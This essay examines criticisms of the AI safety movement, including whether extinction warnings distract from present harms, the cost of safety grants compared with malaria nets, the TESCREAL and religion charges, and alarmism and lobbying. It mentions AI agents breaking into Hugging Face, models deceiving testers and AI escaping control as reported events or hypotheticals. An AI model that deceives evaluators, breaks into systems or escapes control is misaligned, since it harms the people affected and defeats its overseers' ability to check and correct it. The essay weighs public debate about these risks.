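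AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, makes a more careful version of the objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other. They think this stops being possible when people multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. They argue that no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result, so one framework "is designed to override the other".

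The objection is a fair criticism of strong longtermism applied mechanically. It is much weaker against someone who counts only people now alive, because she is comparing AI risk, as one large harm, with others and may find that the money does more good elsewhere.

### What people worry about after reading of extinction

The best evidence about public attention comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

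Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants in the February study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May study rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the June study rated all three.

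The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If worrying about one harm makes people worry less about others, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
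| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. Only the February result falls below the threshold, and it goes against the critics, because people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 in May is consistent with distraction and only just misses the threshold, but the larger June study didn't reproduce it. In June, participants in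 every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

So a few alarming headlines probably don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments are weak evidence about funders and legislators. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, while a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend more on one danger without spending less on something else. Participants also read the headlines only once, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI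 Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went too far in concluding from her study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Search data are broadly consistent with the experiments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as existential risk became news in 2023. Copyright may have been an exception, because searches for it fell slightly when interest in existential risk rose, after controlling for general interest in AI. But many other things affect what people search for, so this is weak evidence either way.

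### Money, researchers and laws

Grants to the critics' organisations grew in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's funding for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

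These sums are small compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so the critics are right about the imbalance. But there is little reason to think Coefficient would otherwise have given the money to the Algorithmic Justice League. Its main alternatives include malaria, farm animals and pandemics. If funding AI safety reduced funding for anything else, it was more likely effective altruism's other causes.

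The figures for researchers are more favourable to the critics. Silva, with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at 5–7% of the total. At the main technical conferences, their share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

Ethics research therefore nearly quadrupled during the period when safety research was said to be displacing it. It might have grown faster without safety research, but safety could equally have drawn people from the rest of machine learning, which is much larger. The safety papers also have little to do with apocalypse. Most are about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave well. Only 28 of 2,182 are mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities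 or biological risks.

Silva and Oduro found that only eight safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. They also cite more worrying studies, in which toxicity filters and alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. In those cases the safety measures directly caused the harm, and more attention to present harms would have improved the safety work.

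Swoboda and colleagues argue that lawmakers have not ignored present harms either. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it applied only to the largest models and he thought smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better, since three of its four sessions on risks covered topics related to existential risk. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

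Most of this evidence is old. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Silva and Oduro cite measures from the governors of California and New York that year as signs of a turn towards catastrophic risk. They also examined AI companies' policies on which discoveries would make them restrict a model. These usually cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most don't require a company to act if its model treats Black users worse, though Nvidia and Cohere have included discrimination. These policies are probably the best evidence that safety researchers' priorities shape what companies watch for. They would be evidence of distraction if companies had dropped rules on discrimination to make room for other risks, but companies may never have had such rules.

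### Whether worries compete

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that people should worry about what AI was already doing instead of about superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied that hardly anyone would apply the same reasoning to other subjects and say that we should worry about today's smaller wars instead of nuclear war, or about pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics. People make this kind of argument more readily when they already think one of the worries is worthless, because they lose nothing by giving it up.

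Some of his readers answered that people do say such things. Early in 2020, for example, journalists told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. That advice was bad because it misjudged the danger of the virus, however limited the public's attention was. Much the same may be true of AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control underlies many other disputes, including the one over whether resources are limited.

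*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for instance, prioritizes bias and job losses on the grounds that none of the things that would make superintelligence dangerous had yet appeared. That would be a good reason to spend less on guarding against superintelligence even if the spending took nothing from other causes. The argument has become less convincing since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

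Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They found little support for either premise. They argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives in industries such as tobacco have long dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products.

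Their criticism of the causal story is good, but it doesn't show that distraction never happens. They concede that there may be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce the danger. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to want the same check from someone with less at stake, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

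Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, accept that people will go on disagreeing about probabilities and suggest borrowing methods from corporate risk management. A chemical company, for example, may face spills this year and the end of its business model later. Sensible managers would work on both, in proportion to each one's likelihood and impact. They might also accept an unlikely risk for now, so counting extinction as a risk doesn't commit anyone to spending heavily on it.

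The analogy shows that the two concerns are compatible, but a company has managers who can divide the work, and nobody does that for society. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher whom Sætra and Danaher quote, replied that research funding and attention are limited. Political agendas are limited too. The Senate can't debate two bills at once, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to two places. Sætra and Danaher grant that the objection has force if attention is scarce.

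The strength of this objection depends on which policies are competing. A rule that lets independent auditors examine AI models could help with both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, so supporters of both causes could back it while legislators are interested. A law that applies only to the few largest models does nothing about a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. If that law uses up a legislature's one chance to regulate AI that year, critics have a legitimate complaint. They would need to show that it displaced a law on present harms that was ready to pass, which is a much more specific claim than they usually make.

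### A grant not made to malaria prevention

Effective altruists already accept that causes compete for money. A foundation that gives $10 million to AI safety can't also give that $10 million to malaria prevention. At about $5,500 per life saved, the grant's opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative given up) is roughly 1,800 lives, most of them young children's.

Funding for global health held up while AI funding grew, but the new money could have gone to the poor instead. Careers involve the same tradeoff, which 80,000 Hours accepted when it decided to concentrate on AI.

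Effective altruists can hardly object to judging a grant by what else the money could have done, because they judge other donations that way. They tell donors that money for an art museum could have saved lives, and the same reasoning applies to a grant for interpreting neural networks. Defenders of AI safety therefore accept that the grant could have bought bed nets, but claim that it does more good than the nets would have done.

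To justify that, they have to show that the grant reduces the danger enough to match the nets, which means cutting the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4.5 million if we count only people now alive. Someone who puts the risk at 5% needs the grant to remove about one part in 225,000 of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% needs the grant to remove one part in 4,500, which is a lot to expect from a single grant. Doubts about the danger therefore strengthen the case for other causes, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point about poverty and global health.

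Defenders of AI safety work also have to show that it wouldn't have happened anyway and that it doesn't help anyone build dangerous systems sooner. Malaria charities have an easier task, because researchers have compared villages that got bed nets with villages that didn't. A safety funder can point to a method that a company adopted or a test that caught a fault before release, but can't observe what would have happened without the grant. Reasonable people will weigh this evidence differently, and some will prefer to fund bed nets.

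The same test applies to critics who want the money to go to AI's present harms. Moving $10 million from AI safety to audits of biased software would still buy no bednets. Some audits might pass the test easily. A small study that led hospitals across a country to correct a bad algorithm could help a great many sick people for very little money. Other audits would look expensive compared with saving a life for $5,500. Loi and colleagues could reply that people have rights that no benefit elsewhere can simply outweigh, so a donor shouldn't use cost per life saved to rank help for patients who face discrimination. Many people would agree, but this is an objection to comparing causes by cost-effectiveness at all, and it applies to choosing bednets over hospital audits as much as to choosing AI safety.

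## The charge that AI risk is a religion or an ideology

Some critics see no point in weighing AI safety against bednets or hospital audits, because they think people fear superintelligence for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some describe the fear as a kind of religion, others as part of an ideology descended from eugenics, and others as an excuse for a few people to take control.

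### Superintelligence as the end of the world

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the religious comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines and live more or less forever. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and looked forward to a new one where they would have perfect bodies. Geraci found much the same hopes in Moravec and Kurzweil, with computers supplying the new bodies.

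The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among people who expect superintelligence and found despair as well as hope. She has also written about "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. The punishment clearly resembles hell. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which helped make the thought experiment famous.

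Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes an "AI cult" whose members expect to create an all-knowing, sentient being and merge their minds with it. Her main example is Elon Musk, and the description fits some of the people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. It doesn't fit Carlsmith well, since his argument doesn't require a sentient or all-knowing machine and he put the chance of disaster at about 5%. People who await the end of the world also tend to think it is certain and will go well for the faithful, whereas most people in AI safety fear a disaster they think can still be prevented. Still, some writing about AI does resemble religious belief. Bostrom hopes a superintelligence could reverse ageing, and Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that everyone will die if anyone builds one.

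A belief can resemble a religious one and be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it looked like Genesis. Most astronomers accepted it after 1965, when two radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. The resemblance to Genesis gave Hoyle a reason to check whether people liked the theory for its story, but astronomers needed physical evidence, such as the radiation, to judge whether it was right.

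### TESCREAL and the link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 as an acronym for seven beliefs and movements that they think form one bundle.

| Name | Main idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live much longer. |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, many new kinds of mind. |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. |
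| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Nearly the same as extropianism. |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better, as the LessWrong community tries to do. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. |
| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. |

In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres traced the TESCREAL bundle to Anglo-American eugenics. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. His followers tried to stop people they considered unfit from having children, in some countries by forced sterilisation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's account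 of a second wave of eugenics, in which new genetic technology would let parents choose their children's traits. Organised transhumanism developed around the same time, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because such systems can be tested properly. This is sensible engineering advice regardless of what Huxley believed, and it is close to Karnofsky's old hope that advanced AI would consist of tools.

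The TESCREAL concept has some use because it identifies assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. But in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan points out that both men hold several unusual assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. American Republicans and Democrats would similarly seem to have much in common to a medieval peasant. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

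Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The acronym also covers both people who want to build superintelligence immediately and people who want to ban it, so it does little to predict what someone will do. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all of the views, and presents the thesis as a claim about what drives the race to build general AI. That version is easier to defend, but it does much less to explain why a particular person fears general AI.

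Brennan spends much of the reply criticizing Torres's hope that people will slow or halt technological innovation, which would be terrible for premature babies and anyone else who depends on machines. This is a fair criticism of Torres's politics, but it doesn't show that the history is wrong.

Showing that people hold eugenic attitudes, and not only that their ideas have eugenic ancestors, requires evidence about people now, and there is some. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. In a 2013 dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be worth more than saving one in a poor country because of its larger effects on the future. Gebru and Torres have this sort of ranking in mind. But effective altruists began from the idea that lives in poor countries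 count equally, and they still give heavily to global health.

An idea's origins alone prove very little about it. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to find racial bias in hospital software, and nobody thinks their origin discredits the results. Ideas also have many origins. In Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's leaders to science fiction and to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. Both accounts may be accurate, but a critic who can choose among several will naturally pick the most damaging one.

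### When the origin of a belief matters

Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of effective altruism and related movements a mix of absurd ideas. The writer is wary because so many AI doomers come from these movements, but he doesn't think this means AI is fine.

He is right on both counts. The origin of a belief matters when someone would hold it whatever the evidence. You can't learn the time from a clock that stopped at three, even if it happens to be three. Similarly, if a man fears AI only because all his friends do, his fear is no evidence of danger, and a listener has to look for evidence elsewhere.

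Where people learned an argument also affects how much their agreement counts as evidence. If a hundred people learned it from the same blogs, their agreement is far weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Talking Points Memo cites a report that he had spent formative years in London's rationalist scene. What he saw at Anthropic doesn't have the same weakness as evidence, because he couldn't have learned it from a blog.

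Many people who worry about AI don't come from these movements. In 1951, decades before anyone called himself an effective altruist, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, began warning the public in 2023. Hinton had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is no transhumanist, now warns about AI too, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*.

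A critic could say these people picked up the fear from Bostrom's book or its admirers, and some probably did. But Hinton and Bengio had the expertise to reject it and good reason to want to, since it made their life's work look dangerous. Their worry shows that informed people can reach this view without joining the movement. It doesn't show the view is correct, because Yann LeCun, who shared their award, thinks it is mistaken.

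### Lenin and the people who act for humanity

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group of revolutionaries who claimed that their special insight into humanity's future gave them the right to make others comply. He accused effective altruists of trying to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. He also cited Bankman-Fried's promise to spend his fortune protecting humanity as a warning, the Free Press Journal reported.

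The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times also brought up Lenin, along with the French revolutionaries who executed nuns in the name of reason. But it was more careful, calling the usual talk of fanatics "too crude" and saying effective altruists were unlikely to bring back the guillotine. It warned that controlling AI would give them great power, and that many in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it. It also argued that reasoning that leads to an intolerable conclusion must contain a faulty step, and that effective altruists too often enjoy the conclusion instead of looking for that step.

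The doctors who eradicated smallpox could also have claimed to act for all humanity, so that claim can't be the whole problem. Lenin's party also used force and made sure nobody could vote it out. Most AI safety campaigners want legislatures to pass rules, which voters can undo. Rules that restrict access to AI resemble laws on explosives, which few people consider Leninist. Brennan notes that Torres's examples of alarming behaviour include fundraising, working with governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists, all of which are normal for a social movement.

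The critics have better examples. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI, even nuclear-armed ones. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. That's true, and governments would have to agree to the treaty, but few other causes lead a writer to propose one like it. In a 2019 essay, Bostrom considered whether worldwide surveillance might one day be necessary to stop individuals from destroying civilisation with a future invention. He also discussed the dangers of surveillance, but the essay shows how quickly very high stakes can make drastic measures look reasonable.

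The stakes may also affect people whom no movement controls. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had written about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on the campaign group PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many social media users with no apparent interest in superintelligence cheered the attack, so anger at AI companies doesn't depend on any philosophy. Still, a belief that everyone will die could make arson seem like the lesser evil to an unstable person, and campaigners have to plan for that.

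The Economist's worry about private control is the most convincing part of the political charge, because the public can't vote out the directors of an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two members with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days. Effective altruists evidently had less power there than their critics fear. Still, a handful of people had tried to decide who would run a company whose products affect everyone.

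None of this makes AI less dangerous. A machine that could give a small group enormous power is a bigger problem if the group is self-righteous. The charge also doesn't support faster progress, since Maréchal makes a similar complaint about billionaires who want to speed it up.

### What failed doomsdays can tell us

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and thousands of his followers waited for the final date, 22 October 1844. These failures don't by themselves show that predictions of an AI catastrophe will fail too.

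The inference holds only to the extent that the cases are alike. Miller based his arithmetic on scripture, so its failure has no bearing on what a computer can do. The biologist Paul Ehrlich is a closer match. In 1968 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He extended real trends but badly underestimated how much new crops would increase harvests. Someone who extends trends in AI could similarly underestimate how well people will respond.

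Counting failed predictions has a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to count a prediction of extinction that came true. Suppose that humanity has been through 20 dangerous periods. If each had a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the chance of surviving them all was about 12%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 98%. Our survival therefore seems to favour the lower figure by about eight to one. But anyone able to count will find 20 survivals in either case, so some philosophers conclude that we can learn nothing from the count.

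The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. She could never have observed her own death, but she should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survivors can learn something from having survived.

Even so, 20 cases are too few to learn much from. If each period had carried a 1% risk, humanity would still have had an 82% chance of getting through all 20, so the record is little help in telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. People argue about figures of this size for AI, and AI may also have little in common with the earlier dangers.

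The survivors' problem does not excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of survivors to confirm it, so its absence counts fully against him. People who forecast AI catastrophe should therefore expect others to judge them on their predictions of lesser events before it.

### Signs of fixation

It is hard to know why someone believes something, but fixation should be visible in behavior. A fixated person or group wouldn't change their estimates when the evidence changed, would take no interest in other catastrophes, and would punish people who disagreed.

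The rules of probability make the first sign precise. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will try to deceive their testers. If her estimate would rise to 30% if they do, it must fall to 10% if they don't, because the two estimates have to average 20%. If she would become more worried either way, she isn't responding to evidence.

Yudkowsky explained this rule to his readers in 2007. One of his examples was Earl Warren, California's attorney general in 1942, who had treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. People who worry about an AI that hides its aims can easily make the same mistake. Honest behaviour may be weak evidence of safety, since a deceptive system would also behave well, but it must still count as some evidence.

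People who worry about AI risk do change their estimates. The worried experts in the 2023 study lowered theirs a little, Carlsmith raised his, and Karnofsky changed his mind about the whole subject. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, and only later decided that it would probably be fatal. His present confidence is harder to test because he expects disaster from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

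Some critics do worse on this sign. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* complains that, with each new generation of GPT since 2019, Pinker has doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. Pinker has at least admitted that he underestimated it. Transformer found several left-wing publications treating the limits of language models as settled, on the grounds that the models only predict words. The Nation, for example, compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows about two plus three. That may be a tenable view of understanding, but it was no help in predicting that the same systems would win gold medals in mathematics. However, an unchanged estimate isn't always a bad sign, as the sceptics who had expected powerful AI all along show.

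The effective altruism movement also works on other catastrophes, which is evidence against a fixation on AI. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on biosecurity, and Brennan describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus, which counts slightly against the movement. Attention to other catastrophes is a better test of a movement than of a person, since a researcher who works only on AI may be no more fixated than a heart surgeon.

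Penalties for dissent are the movement's weakest point. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over a paper criticising their field, and that people had worried it would cost them funding. Ollie Base's remark about the incentive not to contradict a funder suggests that their experience wasn't unique. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes leaving the movement's stranger parts as "less an ordinary change of mind than a deconversion", though people who leave quietly seldom write about it.

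But critics also get a hearing, and sometimes prize money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest inviting challenges to its own views on AI. One of the two top prizes went to an argument that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to a critique of a well-known argument for expecting AI to escape control. When an outsider published *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a LessWrong member urged others to engage with it despite strongly disagreeing with many parts. A commenter on the EA Forum went further and said the AI safety movement had achieved the exact opposite of its goals.

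Dissent has been risky among sceptics too, if Karnofsky was right that some AI researchers avoided discussing AI risk for fear of looking unserious. An anonymous survey that doesn't ask about funders or friends would be a better guide to people's views than public statements from either camp.

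## The charge of alarmism and how it has been answered

People who welcome evidence and tolerate dissent can still exaggerate. Alarmism means warning more strongly than the evidence supports, whereas a false alarm is a warning of something that then doesn't happen. If a forecaster has good evidence for a 10% chance of a flood, reports that chance, and the river stays low, she has raised a false alarm but hasn't been alarmist. Telling everyone that the flood is certain would be alarmist even if the town flooded.

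### When an unlikely danger justifies a warning

Suppose the town can evacuate for $20 million. A flood would do $1 billion of harm if people stayed, counting deaths as well as property, and $200 million if they left.

| | Flood | No flood | Average cost at a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuate | $220 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Stay | $1 billion | $0 | $100 million |

The mayor should order the evacuation, even though nine times out of ten people will come home to dry houses. Evacuating costs $20 million and prevents $800 million of harm if the flood comes, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 2.5%.

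Some of those people will be less willing to leave next time. Suppose a false alarm makes a quarter of them ignore the next warning, which also concerns a 10% chance of a flood. Evacuating at that chance is worth $60 million on average ($100 million minus $40 million), so losing a quarter of the benefit costs $15 million. If the mayor counts this loss, she should act only when the chance of a flood is above about 4.3%. Exaggeration probably makes the loss of trust worse, because a mayor who promised a flood can't remind people afterwards that she said the chance was only 10%.

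The harm done by a false alarm about AI depends mostly on how people respond. Testing a model before release might delay it by weeks. A long moratorium, as Bostrom worried, might delay cures for diseases that kill people every day. Bad laws can also last longer than the fear that produced them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations, which seems to have been a harmful mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

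A 5% risk could justify compulsory testing but be too small to justify a ban. Someone who states the odds correctly can still go wrong by demanding a remedy those odds don't support.

### Baptists, bootleggers and marketing

Some critics say people exaggerate the danger of AI because they benefit from doing so. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists campaigned for Prohibition because they thought drink ruined lives, and bootleggers benefited because the law closed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks sincere AI campaigners similarly give cover to executives who want rules that would keep out start-ups and free, open-source models. He also suspects that people who are paid to worry about AI are bootleggers themselves.

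Companies in other industries have supported regulation that favours them over their rivals. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the American government power to regulate tobacco products, and its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The company's support did not make cigarettes any less deadly. In AI, the best evidence for Andreessen's charge is that Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can.

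The lobbying of 2026 doesn't fit so well with the story that AI leaders want regulation to protect their own companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants tighter rules on AI, ran for Congress that year. *Mystery Billionaire Takes Aim at JFK'S Only Grandson*, by Gardner, Tomazin and colleagues, reports that a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) attacked him, with backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen's own firm. Brockman's backing is odd if OpenAI's leaders want protective regulation, though perhaps they only want rules they have written themselves. But Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also stalled a plan for a regulator funded by the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Companies seeking protection through regulation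 should want that kind of regulator most, because they could control it.

The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen put more than $3.5 million behind Bores. He told Gardner and colleagues that he estimated AI interests were spending $10 million to defeat Bores.

Another version of the charge is that talk of doom is marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats and inflates companies' boasts. The term describes some writing about AI quite well, but the marketing charge has trouble explaining why people at the companies say they are afraid. If fear were a sales pitch, they should express more of it in public than in private. But Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language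 for the press and are more frightened in private.

Fear also seems to be a poor way to sell AI. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe political attacks over Anthropic's warnings as worrying for investors before its expected stock market launch. They also report that Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella want a more cheerful message to win over the public. A company might still make money from a fear it sincerely has.

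### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until March 2026 and still advises him. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks blames AI alarmism on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He says it includes former Biden officials and organisations linked to effective altruism, and that these organisations push for regulation that would handicap the United States.

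Sacks is right about the funding, since a few donors pay for much of AI safety and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. But Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites the $30 million grant to OpenAI as an example of the movement's spending, and OpenAI was building AI itself.

Some evidence also points to political ambition. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a 2017 speech in which Jason Matheny told an effective altruism conference that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could bring a lot of influence. Matheny later worked for Biden and now runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. An unnamed former defence official told Fox that Matheny had acted on this view by helping believers "infiltrate" think tanks and government. RAND replied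 that Matheny encourages talented young people to enter public service, and that it doesn't approach AI mainly as an existential threat.

The speech is good evidence that effective altruists wanted influence in government, but advocates of most causes want that too, and conspirators rarely explain their plans at a conference. The speech also doesn't show whether the officials they influenced were wrong about AI.

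Sacks and his podcast co-hosts went further in September 2026, suggesting that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. They would need evidence such as messages or payments between the people involved to support this, and Basu's account of the claim includes none.

Sacks has financial interests of his own. His firm's multibillion-dollar portfolio includes stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and government ethics rules made it sell only some of its AI holdings. Trump's financial disclosures show he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Nearly everyone in the argument has a financial interest in AI, so that alone is not enough reason to dismiss what someone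 says about it.

### From a resignation to a White House memo

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began before the warnings of September 2026. In February the company refused to lift its limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human involvement. Singer thinks this may be why it later became a target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

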